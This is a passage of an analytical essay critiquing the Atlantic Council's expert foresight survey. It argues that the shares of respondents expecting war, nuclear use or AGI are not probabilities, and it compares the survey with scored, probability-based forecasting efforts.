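A change of format could explain it. In the first survey, respondents saw a list of possible users, with "nuclear weapons won't be used" as one option among ten. For the 2036 edition, the Council may have first asked whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon, then shown the list only to those who said yes. People tend to think an event is more likely when they see the ways it could happen spelled out, so a plain yes-or-no question would probably get fewer people to say yes. The 2036 account is consistent with this, because it reports actors as shares of those who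 expect nuclear use. Of that group, 60 percent named Russia, 42 percent North Korea and 34 percent the United States. This is only a hypothesis, since the account mentions no change in the question. Its figures are also slightly inconsistent. Sixty percent of 22 percent is about 13 percent, but the account gives 15 percent of all respondents for Russia, a gap too large for rounding.

Fears probably didn't ease in general, because respondents were no less likely than a year earlier to expect a world war or a Chinese attack on Taiwan. In the 2025 edition, 63 percent of those who expected a world war also expected nuclear use. In the 2036 edition that share was at most about 54 percent, even if all of the 22 percent who expected nuclear use were among the 41 percent who expected a world war.

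Some evidence goes against the format explanation too. The 2036 account reports proliferation in the same two steps, but its overall figure hardly changed, possibly because most people think of Iran without being shown a list. The share who expected the United States to use a nuclear weapon even rose, from 5 to 8 percent, so at least some respondents probably changed their assessments of particular countries. The Council could measure the effect of the format by giving half of the next survey's respondents the full list and the other half a yes-or-no question.

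## What the percentages mean as statements about the future

The Atlantic Council classes its survey as foresight, which it says in the 2036 edition prepares people for "an array of possible futures". Yet on the launch page, it calls the same report "The authoritative forecast for the decade ahead". "40 percent expect a world war" means that 40 percent of respondents expect one, but a reader who believes the launch page will probably take it to mean a 40 percent chance of a world war. Nobody can work out the chance from that figure without information that the published results don't contain.

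### Why a 40 percent share isn't a 40 percent chance

Suppose respondents say yes to an event when they think it is more likely than not. If they all give a world war a 40 percent chance, the Council reports that nobody expects one, but if they all give it a 55 percent chance, the Council reports that everybody does.

The share who say yes limits what the group's average probability can be. If 40 percent say yes, their probabilities lie between 50 and 100 percent, and everyone else's lie between 0 and 50. The average is lowest if the first group is barely above 50 and the rest are at 0, which gives 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0 = 20 percent. It is highest if the first group is at 100 and the rest are at 50, which gives 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 percent. For any share s, written as a fraction, the limits are s/2 and (1 + s)/2. *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* discusses similar bounds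 for survey questions such as whether a woman expects to have more children, and considers asking for probabilities instead.

| Expectation in the 2036 edition | Share who expect it | Lowest possible average probability | Highest possible average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| China tries to take Taiwan by force | 70% | 35% | 85% |
| Artificial general intelligence exists | 58% | 29% | 79% |
| Another world war breaks out | 40% | 20% | 70% |
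| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 22% | 11% | 61% |

The range is 50 points wide whatever the share, so the ranges for any two questions overlap. Respondents could give an attack on Taiwan and the use of a nuclear weapon the same average probability, say 50 percent, and still produce shares of 70 and 22 percent. That is unlikely in practice, and the event with the larger share will usually have the higher average, but the shares don't show how much higher.

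Two hypothetical groups of 100 people could both produce the headline "40 percent expect a world war" with very different average forecasts. In the first group, 40 people put the chance of a world war at 55 percent and 60 put it at 5 percent, for an average of 25 percent. In the second, 40 people say 90 percent and 60 say 45 percent, for an average of 63 percent. A defense ministry would plan very differently for those two averages.

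The limits also depend on how likely an event must seem before respondents agree that it will happen. Some may "somewhat agree" that China will attack Taiwan because a 30 percent chance already seems alarming. If everyone who saw at least a 30 percent chance agreed, and 40 percent of respondents did so, the average probability estimate across all respondents could be anywhere from 12 to 58 percent. If agreeing took at least a 70 percent chance, the range would be 28 to 82 percent.

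In the Council's 2025 edition, Aylward and colleagues compare a share of respondents with a probability. They write that the 40 percent result "tracks with" the worries of other experts, and cite the historian Philip Zelikow, who gave "worldwide warfare" a probability of 20 to 30 percent. But a respondent who gave a world war a 20 to 30 percent chance over the decade would most likely have answered no.

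### Scoring, and one early test

To score a forecast, an analyst needs a clearly defined event, a deadline, a probability, and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Herbst put the chance that Putin would lose power in 2023 at up to 25 percent. Putin stayed in power, so the top of that range scores (0.25 − 0)², or about 0.06. A forecast of 80 percent would have scored 0.64, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Luck can decide a single score, so analysts average over many forecasts.

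The survey's events have deadlines, but respondents don't give probabilities, and some of the events are loosely defined. The Council describes a world war as a multifront conflict among great powers, but doesn't specify in its accounts of the findings which countries count as great powers. An analyst with the individual answers could still mark each yes or no as right or wrong, though that would treat a respondent who is 51 percent sure the same as one who is certain.

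The Council doesn't appear to have graded any past edition, though other organizations do grade their yearly forecasts. *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026), by the geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor, calls a public record of the firm's accuracy "essential". In GZERO Media's *Hold us accountable*, an analyst reviews the ten top risks that the consultancy Eurasia Group listed for 2023. Both firms grade their own work, which makes generous grades more likely. Eurasia Group's first risk was that Russia would be on track to become the world's most dangerous rogue state and the war in Ukraine would be no closer to an end, and the analyst's verdict is "Check and check". The Council could grade its own list of risks and opportunities for 2023 more rigorously, because every scenario on it had a probability and a one-year deadline.

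The survey's deadlines are years away, but one event it asked about has already happened. Aylward and colleagues report that in late 2024, more than a third of respondents expected Israel to fight a direct war with Iran by 2035. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, about six months after the survey closed, and the United States joined in.

This result could count as a success, because a sizable minority saw the war coming, or as a failure, because most respondents didn't say they expected it. Treating the share as a probability of 35 percent gives a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than a forecast of 50 percent would get. But events with a 35 percent chance should happen about one time in three, so a single war can't show that 35 percent was too low. The question also covered ten years, so respondents who said yes didn't necessarily expect a war within months.

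The wording is also ambiguous. Alan Pino, a former US national intelligence officer for the Near East, notes in the same edition that Israel and Iran had already attacked each other's territory. The authors don't say what would make such exchanges a direct war, so two respondents with the same view of the future could have given opposite answers. Pino's comment has held up rather well. He wrote that Israeli officials probably thought conditions were ripe for striking Iran's nuclear program, but knew they would need American military support to do lasting damage.

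Scoring the answers before the decade ends also creates a bias. If an event happens, its question can be scored immediately, but if it doesn't, the question can't be scored until the decade is over. Any early scorecard will therefore contain mostly events that happened, which will make respondents who often answer yes look more accurate than they are.

### What the Council's own experts dispute

Few outcomes are known yet, so the disagreements that the Council prints beside its findings are a useful check. In a comment in the 2036 edition (Aylward and colleagues), Lipsky and Yin say respondents are probably wrong about China overtaking the American economy. They argue that this was conventional wisdom before the pandemic, but that economists have since moved away from it. They point out that Bloomberg Economics once expected China to pass the United States in nominal GDP by the early 2030s,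 and in 2023 moved the date to the mid-2040s. In 2024 the American economy grew by 2.8 percent, compared with the 1.6 percent the IMF had projected five years earlier, while China fell short of its projection.

Their case is strong if "top economic power" means the largest nominal GDP. Respondents may have had something else in mind, such as manufacturing or trade. China's economy is already the larger one after adjusting for price differences. Part of the dispute may therefore be about what the question means.

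Kroenig is also skeptical of American decline. In the 2025 edition he calls predicting it "a national pastime with a poor track record", and lists as failed the predictions that the Soviet Union, Japan and China would overtake the United States. The China example is premature, because some of the forecasts that Lipsky and Yin cite gave dates in the 2030s.

Herbst's objection, also in the 2025 edition, applies to the whole method. Respondents "are not seers", he writes, and nobody designs survey questions to bring out what a seer might know. He expects Ukraine to recover much of its occupied territory if it gets enough American weapons and economic support, and he expects the Kremlin to gain political control of the country if American aid stops. A respondent who agreed with him would still have had to pick one ending for the war. That choice would have depended on a guess about American policy,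 but the survey would have counted it as a view about Ukraine.

These experts could be wrong as well, and the Council publishes no scores for them either.

### When opinions go together

In the 2036 edition, 70 percent of respondents who expect the United States to be the leading military power also expect it to keep its alliances in Europe, Asia and the Middle East, compared with 49 percent of those who expect another power to lead. Aylward and colleagues conclude that there is "a link between US military leadership" and the survival of the alliances.

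The gap is too large to be sampling noise, and Aylward and colleagues found almost the same one a year earlier (67 percent versus 46 percent), when they wrote only that the answers "appear correlated". That wording was better, because the figures show only that people who hold one opinion tend to hold the other. A respondent who is generally confident about the United States will say yes to both, whether or not military power and alliances are connected. Even if they are, alliances could strengthen military power rather than the reverse, since allies provide bases that help the United States stay ahead.

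General gloom may explain other patterns. In the 2036 edition, 83 percent of those who expect a democratic depression think the world will be worse off, while 66 percent of those who expect a democratic renaissance think it will be better off. The first group is also more likely to expect the UN, the World Trade Organization and the IMF to lose influence. But mood can't explain everything. In the 2024 edition, Aylward and colleagues found that respondents who expected American military dominance were about as likely as others to expect a world with several centers of power (73 versus 72 percent).

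Markus Garlauskas, who directs the Council's Indo-Pacific Security Initiative, is more careful with a similar comparison. Many respondents expect both American military superiority and a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and he infers that they believe military power alone won't deter Beijing. A survey can support that conclusion because it is about respondents' beliefs. The heading above his comment in the Atlantic Council's PDF, "Military power alone won't deter China", presents the belief as a fact about China.

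### Yearly swings

People tend to give recent events too much weight, a tendency known as recency bias. Aylward and colleagues noticed something like it in the 2024 edition, when the share of respondents who expected global cooperation to grow most in public health had fallen from 25 to about 14 percent in a year. They suggested that public health was losing priority as COVID-19 receded, although the risk of another pandemic hadn't diminished.

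They don't apply the same caution to Taiwan. When the share expecting an attack fell to 50 percent in the 2023 survey, they suggested that experts were reassessing China's intentions or capabilities. But when it climbed back to 70 percent, they wrote that an attack was becoming more likely, treating a change in experts' answers to the same question as a change in the actual risk.

Each survey covers a ten-year period that shares nine years with the previous survey's period, so the real risk would change greatly only if news altered the outlook for most of a decade. The share of respondents who say yes can change greatly after much smaller shifts in opinion. If 20 out of 100 respondents raise their probability estimates from 45 to 55 percent, the share who say yes rises by 20 points, while the average probability rises by only 2 points.

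In a year, the share of respondents expecting the war in Ukraine to end on terms favorable to Russia fell from 47 to 34 percent, and the share expecting a frozen conflict rose from 43 to 52 percent. The earlier survey took place soon after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, when it was unclear how much Washington would continue to support Kyiv. A year later, Herbst wrote that American policy "largely did not veer in Putin's direction". Respondents may have learned from events, as good forecasters should. They were not just following the headlines, which were full of talk of a possible negotiated settlement during the later survey.

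The news seems to have had more influence on views of the BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In the 2025 edition, 43 percent expected it to become more capable and 31 percent less capable. Lipsky calls the group's prospects "vastly overstated" in these answers and suspects that press coverage of its expansion is why. Yet after the American tariff increases of 2025, the share of respondents who named declining trade due to protectionism as the top threat to prosperity fell from 14 percent to 5. A swing in the survey may or may not come from a change in the risk, so it is a reason to ask what changed respondents' minds.

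### Surveys that ask for numbers

In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report on a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, ran from April to June 2026, with 362 responses. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how widely the ability to build the most advanced AI would be spread by 2035, from two or three actors at one end to dozens at the other. The answers formed two clusters, with 46 percent expecting concentration and 54 percent expecting diffusion. An average would have suggested a moderate consensus, though only 10 percent of respondents placed themselves between 40 and 60.

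The slider numbers aren't probabilities either. A respondent who chooses 30 is describing a fairly concentrated world, but may be sure of it or guessing. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, therefore asks separately how confident respondents are. It also asks how much events such as a conflict between the United States and China would shift their estimates. Asking about these shifts is a more direct way to learn what experts believe about cause and effect than comparing their answers to separate questions, though the result is still opinion.

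The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does contain probabilities. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a median year of 2047.

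Multiplying 80 percent by 25 percent gives a rough overall chance of 20 percent by 2039. A panelist with that view would have answered no to the Atlantic Council's question about 2036, to which 58 percent answered yes. The definitions differ, so the comparison doesn't settle which group is right. The panel may well be too cautious. Its experts forecast the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May.

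Asking for numbers makes forecasts easier to check. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from political experts, a forecasting community and AI systems, and tracks which questions have since been resolved. Numbers don't prevent mistakes, though. Below *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel announcement, a commenter thanks the institute for revising its report after an error over a question that asked people to predict a later judgment by others.

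People who work in security aren't necessarily good at giving such numbers. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the likelihood that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Most of the statements were about current facts, but the officials were even more overconfident about future events.

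The officials also leaned toward believing whatever statement they saw. In one experiment, half of them estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the reverse. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 pairs they added up to 110. The Atlantic Council often asks whether people agree that something will happen, so the same tendency could raise its figures.

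The officials gave quick answers to a questionnaire, as the Council's respondents do, and slower work can turn out differently. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites an earlier analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found them underconfident. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence also did better, averaging 0.274 against 0.291 for the others.

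### Expectations without a forecast

The Council can reply that expectations are worth knowing even if they turn out wrong. Garlauskas finds the rise in fears about Taiwan "reassuring", because he thinks alarm will lead the United States and its allies to prepare. Kroenig hopes that the United States will prove respondents wrong about nuclear use by strengthening deterrence. A warning that prevents the event it warns of will appear on a scorecard as a failed forecast.

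This is a good argument for running the survey but a weak one for calling the result an authoritative forecast. It also doesn't favor yes-or-no questions, because foresight has to cover unlikely futures too. If every respondent gave nuclear use a 20 percent chance, governments would have good reason to prepare. But if respondents answered yes only to events they considered more likely than not, the Council would report that nobody expected nuclear use.
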